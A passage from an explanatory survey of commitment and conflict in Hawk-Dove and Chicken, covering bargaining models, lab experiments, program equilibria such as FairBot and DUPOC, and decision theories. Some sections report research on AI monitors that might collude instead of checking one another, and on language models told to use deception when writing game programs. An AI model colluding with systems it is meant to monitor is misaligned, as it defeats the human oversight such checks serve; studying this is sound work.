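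This model has no 40% threshold because failing to agree is no worse than giving in to a demand for everything: both give a payoff of 0. If the other player is trying to take it all, you lose almost nothing by trying too, and you win if their attempt fails and yours doesn't. In Hawk-Dove, a crash leaves you 4 points worse off than yielding, which gives players a reason to hold back. So the model's near-certain conflict doesn't carry over to Hawk-Dove, though it shows how much the outcome depends on a crash being worse than yielding.

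A commitment can also work at first and lapse later. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), bargaining has no fixed end, commitments lapse at random, and a player whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The players begin with incompatible commitments and agree once one lapses, so the conflict delays agreement but doesn't permanently prevent it. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the final terms.

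### Putting a price on backing down

Conflict disappears from several of these models if backing down carries a penalty that both players know beforehand. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo 1996), each player announces a share of a cake and can later accept less by taking a penalty. If the announced shares add up to more than the whole cake, the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains, determines the split after taking these penalties into account. The only equilibrium wastes nothing, and a player gets a larger share if their penalty rises faster as they back down further.

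In *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, Dutta (2012) replaces the formula with a final move in which each player either stands firm or accepts what the other has left. Suppose the prize is 4 points, players get nothing if they fail to agree, and a player who backs down takes a penalty of 1 point for every point they concede.

Say you demand 3.5, leaving 0.5, and the other player responds by demanding 2. The two demands exceed the prize by 1.5, and whoever backs down loses that amount. Backing down would leave the other player with 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which is worse than no deal, so they will stick to their demand. You would get 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by backing down, which is better than no deal, so you will give in. Their commitment is credible because your large demand left them so little.

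Because of such replies, each player gets between 4/3 and 8/3 in equilibrium. If the penalty for backing down is 10 points per point conceded, the range narrows to between 1.90 and 2.10. If the penalty is 2 for you and 1 for the other player, you get between 2 and 3.

HawkBot can't adjust its demands like this. It demands the whole prize and can't back down. When retreat is impossible, every division of the prize is an equilibrium, whereas in this model a very high penalty for retreating rules out almost every division but one.

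*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) extends the model to many rounds, with new demands in each. If the players would renegotiate any wasteful plan, they agree immediately. As the penalty for backing down becomes very large for both, the split comes to depend only on their relative penalties and relative patience. If the penalties are equal, and a point in the next round is worth 0.95 of a point now to you but only 0.9 to the other player, you get twice as much as they do. Without the renegotiation assumption, there are also equilibria with delayed agreement, in which the players can open with extreme demands and soften them over time.

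Backing down from a commitment might mean losing votes, a job as a union official, or face. In talks with the United States between 1985 and 1988, Canada publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters of its Arctic islands. Once Canadians saw the issue as a challenge to their sovereignty, their government had little room to compromise. In a later round, the negotiators avoided discussing sovereignty.

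Another way to counter a commitment is to leave out the player who made it. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* considers groups whose members can declare that they will reject any offer below some threshold, where each declaration binds only with a certain probability. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains, but there is none under majority rule, presumably because nobody wants to demand so much that the majority excludes them. This remedy isn't available in two-player Chicken, where neither player can deal with someone else instead.

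### People who can commit

In experiments, people's use of commitment falls well short of the theory at first, and they often need practice. Palacio García and Cortés Aguilar (2010) tested commitment in *Never Retreat, Never Surrender*, with 144 students in Granada. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk got 8 euros and the Dove got 4. Two Doves got 5 each, and two Hawks got 2 each. One player, the sender, chose a policy that set a response to each of the other player's possible moves. The other player chose a single move.

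In one version, the other player knew nothing about the sender's policy. In another, the sender could reveal it. In a third, the sender could announce a policy but follow a different one. Everyone played once, then unexpectedly played ten more times against different opponents.

| Result in the last round | Policy hidden | Policy revealed if the sender wishes | Announcement not binding |
|---|---|---|---|
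| Only the sender plays Hawk | 20% | 62% | 14% |
| Only the other player plays Hawk | 20% | 7% | 68% |
| Both play Dove | 0% | 24% | 4% |
| Both play Hawk | 60% | 7% | 14% |
| Sender's average payoff | 3.6 euros | 6.6 euros | 4.3 euros |

In the first game, senders earned an average of 5.5 to 5.9 euros in all three versions, with no significant difference. The power to commit made a difference only after practice. Senders who could reveal their policy did so 58% of the time in the first five repeated rounds and 86% of the time in the last five. Their use of the policy "Hawk whatever you do" rose from about 50% to 71%.

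Most non-binding announcements were lies. Of the senders who made one, 66% planned to give the best response to whatever the other player did, but only 4% both planned this and admitted it. The other players seem to have learned not to believe these announcements, and gave way after only 27% of them.

People seem to recognize the value of commitment when they can buy it as a role. In the Hawk-Dove experiment in *Bidding to Commit*, one player in each pair could not change their move after making it, while the other could. The committed players got their preferred outcome more often. Most people bid more for the committed role than for the flexible one, though slightly less than it was worth.

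Less obvious commitments take longer to learn. Poulsen and Roos (2010) let people commit to not looking at a demand they were about to receive, so that it could not influence them. Participants learned to do this only after a substantial number of rounds.

In those experiments only one player could commit. Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2003), in *Non-Excludable Public Good Experiments*, gave the option to both, which makes their experiment the closest to the HawkBot stage. Sixty Japanese students played 15 paid rounds in pairs, never meeting the same person twice. Each could contribute to a fund that benefited both. Beforehand, they chose at the same time whether to commit to contributing nothing. If everyone then maximised their own payoff, the results would be:

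| | Other commits | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **You commit** | 706, 706 | 8,278, 2,658 |
| **You wait** | 2,658, 8,278 | 7,345, 7,345 |

This game is Hawk-Dove, and in its mixed equilibrium each player commits 32% of the time. The students committed 20% of the time on average, and less often as the rounds went on.

Students stopped committing because those who committed alone earned less on average than pairs in which nobody did, not because they were being generous. When only one student had committed, the other would have earned the most by contributing 11 units, but contributed less than that in 92 of 136 cases. Contributing 7 instead of 11 cut the uncommitted student's payoff from 2,658 to 2,210, and the committed student's from 8,278 to 4,018. Uncommitted students could therefore punish committed ones while giving up little themselves. That isn't possible in the running example,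 where resisting a HawkBot means losing 4 points.

Chlaß and Miettinen also let both sides commit, but to any amount they liked. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena bargained in pairs over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. A proposer offered a division and a responder decided the smallest amount to accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In some sessions nobody could commit beforehand, in some only the responder could, and in the rest both could.

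Chlaß and Miettinen explain that, in theory, a responder who can commit should insist on 10 euros. This should hold even if the proposer can commit too, because a proposer with any doubt about the responder's demand does better to wait and match it. Like the player whom custom favours in Hawk-Dove, the proposer would have an advantage that gives the other side the stronger reason to commit.

No responder committed to 10 euros, and their commitments averaged about 6.45. When both sides could commit, proposers also made commitments, and by the last rounds almost everyone insisted on 5 or 6 euros. Nearly all pairs then reached a deal. Compared with the sessions without commitment, agreement by the final round was 26 percentage points more likely when both sides could commit and 21 points more likely when only the responder could.

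So commitment reduced conflict here, but it increases conflict in the HawkBot stage. Much of the difference probably comes from what people could commit to. Two players can both insist on half of 12 euros without clashing, while two HawkBots clash because each demands the whole prize. A preference for equal shares can't fully explain the result, because proposers asked for much more than half when nobody could commit. Chlaß and Miettinen think that people also cared about how much choice each side left the other, and showed restraint when the other side did.

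## Does it help if the players can read each other's programs?

HawkBot plays Hawk against everyone, so two HawkBots always fight. A player could instead make a commitment that depends on the other player's, such as to share with anyone who has promised to share and fight everyone else.

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If you commit to making the same move as the other player, and they commit to making the opposite of yours, no pair of moves keeps both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy. If you and the other player both commit to matching, you can keep your promises by both playing Hawk or both playing Dove, and the commitments don't determine which will happen.

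### Metagames

In 1971, Nigel Howard avoided this problem with *metagames*, in which commitments come in levels and each commitment can depend only on those at lower levels.

At the first level of Hawk-Dove, you choose a move and the other player chooses a policy for responding to it. They have four policies: always Hawk, always Dove, match your move, or do the opposite. Both players playing Dove is not an equilibrium here, because the other player gains by switching to a policy that answers Dove with Hawk.

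At the second level, you choose how to respond to each of those four policies, which gives you 16 possible rules. One rule is to play Dove if the other player's policy is to match, and Hawk otherwise. If they match, you both play Dove and get 2 each. If they switch to always playing Hawk, you both play Hawk and crash, and if they switch to either of the other two policies, you take the whole prize. You can't gain by switching either, because a matcher would answer your Hawk with Hawk, so sharing is now an equilibrium.

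The levels rule out contradictions, but they also give the players different roles, because one has to respond to the other's policy. Two identical players have no obvious way to decide which one responds. The number of policies also grows quickly, and at the third level the other player would have 65,536 to choose from. Kalai and colleagues suspect that this complexity is why Howard's model found few applications.

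### A program that shares with its copy

A computer program is both a list of instructions and a text that other programs can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traced this idea to John von Neumann and used it to define conditional commitments without levels. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other's text before choosing a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one.

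Here is a program for the running example:

1. If the other program's text is identical to this one, play Dove.
2. Otherwise, play Hawk.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this kind of program *CliqueBot*. If you both submit it, you both play Dove and get 2. If only the other player submits it, they play Hawk, and you get 0 if your program plays Dove or −4 if it plays Hawk. Both submitting CliqueBot is therefore a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching.

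Tennenholtz's own example was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program loses nothing by punishing a stranger because defecting is the best reply to every move. In Hawk-Dove, a program can lose a lot by punishing, as when CliqueBot crashes into HawkBot, just as Refuser does.

Refuser shares with any opponent that shares, but CliqueBot fights any program that differs from it by even a single character. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld told Filan that an extra space would break the scheme, and so would writing the same rule the other way round ("if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate").

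A mismatch in a Prisoner's Dilemma leaves the players where they would have been without the programs, but in Hawk-Dove it causes a crash, as when two Refusers mistake each other for HawkBots. If more than one in nine pairs of intended copies fail to match, the players do worse on average than in the ordinary mixed equilibrium. Programs that two people write separately will almost never match.

Looser text checks are easier to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. He thought the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

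### Hiring a lawyer

Kalai and colleagues avoid contradictions by letting a commitment depend on the other player's commitment, but not on the move that results from it. For example, a shop could promise to match the price a competitor advertises, but not to undercut whatever price the competitor ends up charging.

Their example is a divorce. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is aggressive towards everyone, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. A spouse can also refuse to commit and just make a move, which the other side's lawyer can't see in advance. Kalai and colleagues give the couple the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs of the running example, the choices are worth:

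| Your choice | Against a flexible lawyer | Against a tough lawyer | Against Dove, no lawyer | Against Hawk, no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| **Tough lawyer** | −4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| **Dove, no lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Hawk, no lawyer** | −4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does, but this isn't true in Hawk-Dove. Two flexible lawyers are still an equilibrium, but if your spouse has hired a tough lawyer, you do best to hire no lawyer and play Dove. That outcome is also an equilibrium, worth 4 to your spouse and 0 to you.

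### Which payoffs are possible?

The worst the other player can do to you is play Hawk for certain, and you can still get 0 by playing Dove, so no equilibrium can give you less than 0. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium exists for every pair of payoffs that gives each player at least 0 and that the players could produce by independently choosing their moves or the odds of their moves. Game theorists call a result like this a *folk theorem*, after a similar one about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

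In the running example, the theorem covers every pair of payoffs that are at least 0 each and total no more than 4. This includes 4 and 0, 2 and 2, and 0 and 4. To get 3 and 1, both players submit a program with these instructions:

1. If the other program's text is different, play Hawk.
2. If it is identical and this is player 1's copy, play Hawk half the time and Dove half the time.
3. If it is identical and this is player 2's copy, play Dove.

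Player 2 gets only 1, but any other program would get at most 0. There are also wasteful equilibria. In one, both players use the same program, which plays Hawk about 58% of the time against a copy of itself and always against any other program. Each player then averages 0, which is as bad as the endless series of commitment stages.

Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger theorem that includes payoffs the players can reach only by coordinating their moves. They can coordinate through a lottery that neither controls. For instance, each player randomly puts a 0 or a 1 in their program, and player 1 gets the prize if the two digits match. As long as one player picks 0 and 1 with equal probability, the other can't change the odds. The players don't need the lottery in Hawk-Dove with these payoffs, because sharing already gives each of them 2 without any waste. The lottery is useful in games where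 the players can't split the prize and one of them has to take it all.

Programs make sharing possible, but it is only one of the equilibria the theorem allows. Suppose you submit the program that gives you 3, and the other player submits the mirror image, which gives them 3. The texts differ, so both programs play Hawk and you crash. To avoid this, the players have to agree on a program, which means agreeing on how to divide the prize.

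Moving first is still an advantage. If you can publish your program before the other player writes theirs, you could choose one that gives you 3.9 and them 0.1. Their best reply is to submit a copy, since any other program gets them at most 0.

### Sharing without identical programs

A more useful program would look at what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. If two programs run each other to find out, neither finishes, so Barasz and colleagues had programs search for proofs about each other instead. The researchers studied only the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their programs never refer to the payoffs, so we can relabel cooperation as Dove and defection as Hawk.

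*FairBot* plays Dove if it can prove that its opponent will play Dove against it, and Hawk otherwise. It is a working version of Refuser because it plays Hawk against HawkBot and Dove against programs that provably play Dove against it.

Two Refusers could both share or both fight without contradiction. For two FairBots, *Löb's theorem*, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, determines which they do. By this theorem, any proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S.

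Let S be the statement "both FairBots play Dove". If S had a proof, each FairBot could find it and would play Dove because the proof shows that the other does, so S would be true. The proof system can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Both FairBots therefore find a proof of S, play Dove and share the resource.

Two FairBots are also an equilibrium in the running example. A program that plays Hawk against FairBot gets −4, because FairBot can't prove the false claim that the program plays Dove, and so plays Hawk too. A program that plays Dove gets at most 2. The two FairBots can be written in different languages and even use somewhat different proof systems.

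FairBot also shares with a program that always plays Dove, although FairBot could take the whole prize by playing Hawk. *PrudentBot* fixes this by adding a second test. It plays Dove only if it can prove that its opponent will play Dove against it and would play Hawk against HawkBot. It shares with FairBot and with its own copy, but gets 4 from a program that always plays Dove.

#### The default matters

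FairBot can search for as long as it likes, which a real program can't. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that give up when they have checked every proof up to a certain length. They too considered only the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they proved theorems rather than running experiments. Two of their programs, with the moves relabelled, are:

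- *DUPOC* ("defect unless proof of cooperation") plays Hawk unless it finds a proof that its opponent will play Dove.
- *CUPOD* ("cooperate unless proof of defection") plays Dove unless it finds a proof that its opponent will play Hawk.

If the limit on proof length is high enough, two DUPOCs both play Dove and two CUPODs both play Hawk, even though CUPOD seems friendlier because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length explains both results. DUPOC looks for a proof that its opponent will play Dove, while CUPOD looks for a proof that its opponent will play Hawk, and when two copies of the same program meet, the move they look for becomes self-fulfilling. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% got it wrong.

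The limit on proof length can change the result. A CUPOD that checks only proofs of up to 10 characters plays Dove even against HawkBot, because no proof that HawkBot plays Hawk is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and plays Hawk.

Critch and colleagues couldn't prove what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, but guessed that DUPOC would exploit CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) for a proof system that treats the two moves alike. CUPOD is DUPOC with the names of the moves swapped. Swapping the names in a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail, and in either case the programs make opposite moves. DUPOC never plays Dove against a program that plays Hawk, so DUPOC plays Hawk and CUPOD plays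 Dove.

With the payoffs of the running example, the results are:

| | Against DUPOC | Against CUPOD | Against HawkBot | Against a program that always plays Dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 2 | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| **CUPOD** | 0 | −4 | −4 | 2 |

CUPOD never does better than DUPOC here, and its mistakes cost more than they would in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since two CUPODs crash.

### Simulations that stop at random

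Proofs about a program are hard to find if nobody understands how it works, as with a large neural network. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returned to simulation and found a way to make it end. His program cooperates with some small probability, without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose the small probability is 1%. When two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, for an average of 99 simulations. Eventually a simulated program plays Dove without simulating its opponent. Each program up the chain then copies that move, so both players play Dove and share. Oesterheld compares this to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

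Against HawkBot, the program plays Hawk 99% of the time. This deters HawkBot, which would average −3.92 points. But two of these programs aren't quite an exact equilibrium in the running example. A program that played Hawk about once in 600 games would gain roughly 0.00002 points, because its opponent would copy only 99% of its Hawks. So a result for the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't always carry over exactly to Hawk-Dove.

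With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the simulations multiply faster than the random stops end them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by letting the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many imaginary earlier rounds to simulate, then responds to everything that happened in them.

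With the shared sequence of random numbers, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimum. In Hawk-Dove, these include 2 for each player, or 3.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, there are games in which simulation-based programs cannot sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

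### Modal Chicken

FairBot and DUPOC answer Hawk with Hawk, which suits the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken the best reply to Hawk is Dove. The forum post *Modal Chicken* tries to build proof-searching programs that play Dove when they should. "Modal" refers to the branch of logic that deals with what a system can prove.

The post's first program, *CarefulBot*, plays Dove if it can prove that its opponent will play Hawk, and plays Hawk otherwise. It plays Dove against HawkBot and Hawk against a program that always plays Dove, as Yielder does.

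The post also gives a supposed proof that two CarefulBots both play Dove, but a commenter on *Modal Chicken* pointed out that this can't be right. CarefulBot plays Dove only after proving that its opponent plays Hawk. If both played Dove, both would have proved something false. So neither finds a proof, both play Hawk, and they crash. The post wrongly assumed that if CarefulBot makes a certain move, there must be a proof that it does.

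Commenters suggested calling this program BoldBot and using the name CarefulBot for one that plays Dove unless it can prove that its opponent will play Dove. Two copies of this new CarefulBot both play Dove. If either played Hawk, it would have proved that the other plays Dove, which would be false because identical programs make the same move.

#### The stronger prover

One commenter then asked what happens if the two programs use proof systems of different strength. The weakest is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Each stronger system adds an axiom that the previous one has no contradictions.

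When two repaired CarefulBots meet, the one with the stronger system wins. If the stronger program had a proof that the weaker one will play Dove, it would play Hawk. The weaker program could not have proved that its opponent would play Dove, because its system proves nothing false of this kind, and the stronger system can prove this from one of its axioms. The weaker program would therefore play Dove by default. So if the stronger program has a proof that the weaker one plays Dove, the weaker one does play Dove, and by Löb's theorem the stronger program can find such a proof. The commenter's argument omitted this last step, and the commenter later had doubts about the argument, but the result is correct.

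BoldBot is the repaired CarefulBot with the two moves swapped, so its results are swapped as well:

| | Default move | Two identical programs | Stronger prover against weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BoldBot** (the original CarefulBot) | Hawk | −4 each | 0 for the stronger, 4 for the weaker |
| **Repaired CarefulBot** | Dove | 2 each | 4 for the stronger, 0 for the weaker |

In both cases, the stronger program predicts what the weaker one will do and makes the best response. The weaker program can't predict its opponent, so it makes its default move. Being the stronger program helps if the weaker program's default is to give way, and hurts if its default is to press on. If everyone submits BoldBots, each player would prefer theirs to be the weaker prover.

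The repaired CarefulBot has the Yielder's weakness too, since HawkBot gets 4 against it. Two repaired CarefulBots share, but they are not an equilibrium because either player could do better by switching to HawkBot.

#### AstuteBot

Roughly, the post's second program, *AstuteBot*, plays Hawk if it can prove that its opponent could predict this and would then play Dove. Otherwise it plays Dove. According to the post, AstuteBot takes the prize from the original CarefulBot, yields it to HawkBot, and shares it with a copy of itself.

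These results are less reliable. A commenter couldn't work out what AstuteBot was supposed to do, and noted that the formal conditions in its description don't match the plain English. The post ends with a caveat that all of it may be nonsense. AstuteBot's win over the original CarefulBot is still plausible, since CarefulBot gives way to any program it can prove will play Hawk. HawkBot beats CarefulBot in the same way without reasoning. AstuteBot would add the ability to stop playing Hawk when the opponent won't give way.

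*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* looks at proof-based programs more generally. In one of its games, the players' combined payoff is highest when one exploits the other, so they would like a fair lottery to decide who does. Proof-based programs can run this lottery, but in equilibrium they can't get its full benefit if there is a limit on how many layers of simpler programs they can use to test each other. This problem doesn't arise in the running example, because sharing wastes nothing there. A commenter on the post wrote that researchers were increasingly dropping this approach in favour of others.

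### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people designed nearly all the programs in these games by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had large language models write them. The study used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, but not Chicken. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. Players gain 1 point when they take a coin of their own colour and lose 2 points when the other player takes one.

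The researchers first tested whether models could read such programs. The models were given the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% of the time with every name in the code scrambled.

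Next, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for pairs of players and could rewrite them after each of ten matches. Before rewriting, it could see the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The researchers told some players simply to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

The deceptive players attempted the most exploitation but didn't do much better than their opponents. In a population model based on the average payoffs, the plain payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

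The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat. Each match has ten rounds, so a program can respond to what its opponent has done and has little need to read the opponent's code. In a single round of Hawk-Dove, there are no earlier moves to respond to, so these results are weak evidence of how models would play it.

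### How much do the programs need to see?

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that can read only part of their opponent's program. They were interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another but might collude instead. In their model, collusion is mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so more cooperation is worse for the people relying on the checks.

They worked out the result of every pairing of eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD. Nearly all of these results are theorems that they checked by computer in the proof language Lean, though two depend on an open question about the length of proofs. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean code. When the programs could read each other completely, there were equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and no cooperation. Every simulated population in which successful programs spread ended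 up fully cooperative.

They then gave each program only a set of probabilities, based on clues, for which opponent it was facing. A program cooperated if it would have cooperated with a large enough share of the likely opponents. When that threshold was 80% and the clues came from how the opponents behave, every simulated population reached full cooperation once the clues removed at least 48% of the uncertainty. At 47%, the only equilibrium outcome was mutual defection. Programs with a 50% threshold cooperated once the clues removed 14% of the uncertainty, and programs with a 100% threshold needed complete transparency.

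These experiments didn't include Chicken either. But because the programs never refer to payoffs, we can score the results of the pairings with the payoffs of the running example. Two DUPOCs are still an equilibrium, with a payoff of 2 each. Two programs that always defect were an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken they are two HawkBots, and either player would rather switch.

Two lopsided equilibria replace them, both worth 4 to HawkBot and 0 to its opponent. In one, the opponent always plays Dove. In the other, the opponent is a program called DBot, which simulates its own opponent against HawkBot and plays Hawk only if that opponent plays Dove in the simulation. DBot exploits any program that yields to HawkBot, but DBot also yields to HawkBot, so two DBots both play Hawk and crash, which is the level-two problem. Nobody has simulated a population playing Hawk-Dove, so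 it is unclear whether one would settle on DUPOC as reliably as the simulated populations did.

Duclaux and colleagues also proved two theorems that apply to any game, including Hawk-Dove. First, every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium outcome of the program game, however much or little the programs can see. In Hawk-Dove, this means that one player taking everything is always a possible equilibrium outcome. Second, if both players can make their programs choose a different move without changing anything the other program can see, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure equilibria of the original game. Sharing is then not an equilibrium in Hawk-Dove, because a player could replace a program that shares with one that looks the same and plays Hawk.

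## Do evidential and updateless decision theories escape the problem?

Naive decision theory treats the opponent's move as fixed while you choose yours. This is a poor assumption if the opponent is a copy of you or has predicted you. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed other decision theories that handle such opponents better, but these theories help less when both players use them.

*Causal decision theory* ranks acts by what they cause. A causal agent treats as fixed whatever its act can't affect, including a move the opponent has already made. Applying this theory one move at a time is roughly naive decision theory.

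*Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by how good the news would be if you learned you had chosen them. If the other player usually chooses Dove when you do, this counts in favour of Dove, even if neither move affects the other.

Under *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure. A copy that runs the same procedure will make the same choice, and a good predictor will expect it.

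Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Abram Demski explains it in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) with a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, a reliable predictor called Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, causal and evidential agents keep their money, but an updateless agent pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying was worth an average of (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950.

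A functional agent that chooses whole policies behaves like an updateless one in the cases below, so "updateless" covers both from here on.

### Playing against a copy

Suppose your opponent is an exact copy of you, and neither of you can see the other's move. If you play Hawk with probability p, so does the copy, and your expected payoff is

p²(−4) + p(1 − p)(4) + (1 − p)p(0) + (1 − p)²(2) = 2 − 6p².

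Your expected payoff is highest at p = 0, so Dove is best and gets you 2. Playing Hawk a third of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, gets you 4/3, and always playing Hawk gets you −4. If the copy's random numbers also match yours, the payoff is 2 − 6p, and Dove is still best.

Against a copy of itself, an evidential agent plays Dove because choosing Dove is conclusive evidence that the copy does too, and an updateless agent plays Dove because the same procedure produces both moves.

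A causal agent has more trouble. If it leans towards Dove, it has reason to think that the copy does too, which makes Hawk look better, and if it leans towards Hawk, Dove looks better for the same reason. Its beliefs settle only when it expects to play Hawk with probability 1/3, which gives it an expected payoff of 4/3.

Hofstadter (1985) discussed a similar problem for like-minded players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With 20 players, everyone gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect. Defectors always earn more than cooperators in the same group, so a causal agent defects whatever it expects the others to do. But if all 20 are sure to reach the same answer by reasoning, each can get only $57 or $19.

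In the running example, Dove is the best choice against a copy partly because two Doves share the prize without wasting any of it. If they squabbled over it and got only 1 each, playing Hawk with probability p would give each player an expected payoff of 1 + 2p − 7p². The best policy would then be to play Hawk one time in seven, because the occasional win would be worth the small risk of a crash.

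Real opponents are rarely exact copies, but a fairly small chance of meeting one can be enough to make Dove the better choice. Suppose the opponent is a copy with probability r and otherwise plays Dove, which is the case that most favors Hawk. Dove gets you 2 whether or not the opponent is a copy, and Hawk gets you 4 − 8r on average, so Dove is better whenever r is above 1/4.

Two agents can follow the same decision theory without being copies in this sense. As DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, they may model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. An agent might even try to make its reasoning less like its opponent's if it expects the opponent to give way.

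Your choice may also be weaker evidence about the opponent than it seems. Soares argues that people constantly reveal how they make decisions, for instance through their facial expressions, and that others act on what they see. Suppose your opponent has read your face and concluded that you will yield. Switching to Hawk at the last second doesn't change what they saw. You also already know how nervous you feel, so the switch gives you no new evidence about your face. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence*. DiGiovanni uses it to argue that everyday cases rarely separate evidential from causal reasoning. If you resolve to be bold before you meet the opponent, your expression may well change, but a causal agent can see the value of that too.

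### Two kinds of HawkBot

Suppose you face a HawkBot that would have existed whatever you were like. A causal agent yields and gets 0, because refusing would cause a crash. An evidential agent does the same, because refusing wouldn't be evidence of a different opponent. So does an updateless agent, provided it knew from the start that it would meet this kind of HawkBot.

The theories differ on how to respond to an opponent that became HawkBot because it predicted you would yield. A causal agent yields because the opponent is already HawkBot. An evidential agent also yields, because it has seen that the opponent is HawkBot and nothing it does now would be evidence against that. An updateless agent has a policy of refusing to yield, so the opponent expects a crash, doesn't become HawkBot, and shares.

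| Opponent | Causal agent gets | Evidential agent gets | Updateless agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 4/3, if its beliefs settle | 2 | 2 |
| HawkBot that would exist anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Becomes HawkBot if it predicts you will yield | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last 2 depends on the updateless agent being a Refuser. If it were sure that its opponent would adapt to any policy, it would do better to always play Hawk and get 4, as Alice does with her toughest policy. So being updateless doesn't by itself make an agent willing to share.

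The evidential agent gets 0 in the last row because it sees the opponent's move. If it can't see the move, it treats playing Hawk as evidence that the opponent, a reliable predictor, foresaw this and played Dove. It therefore expects 4 from Hawk and 0 from Dove, so it plays Hawk and gets 4. Before the game, an evidential agent should therefore be willing to give up almost 4 points to avoid seeing the opponent's move.

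### When does refusing pay?

An updateless agent usually doesn't know beforehand which kind of HawkBot it will meet. Suppose a share x of its opponents are HawkBots regardless of its policy. The rest predict it perfectly, become HawkBots if they expect it to yield, and share if they expect it to refuse. Refusing then averages

−4x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 6x,

while yielding always gets 0. Refusing is better when x is below 1/3.

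In general, the threshold is V/C, which is also the share of Hawks in the mixed equilibrium. If the cost of losing a fight rises to 400, refusing is the better policy only when fewer than one opponent in 100 would be a HawkBot whether or not the player refuses.

Imperfect prediction makes refusing less attractive. Suppose every opponent tries to predict you and is right with probability a. If you refuse, you get 2 when they are right and −4 when they wrongly expect you to yield, an average of 6a − 4. If you yield, you get 0 when they are right and the whole prize of 4 when they play Dove because they wrongly expect you to refuse, an average of 4 − 4a. Refusing is better only if they are right more than 80% of the time. If some opponents are HawkBots, which play Hawk regardless, and the rest predict you correctly 90% of the time, refusing is still better as long as fewer than one opponent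 in five is a HawkBot.

When prediction is perfect, a Refuser crashes only into HawkBots that it could not have deterred. It therefore loses 4 points in each crash and gets nothing in return, and its gains come from opponents that never became HawkBots. The agent that hands Omega $100 after seeing tails is in the same position.

### Is it better to be a rock?

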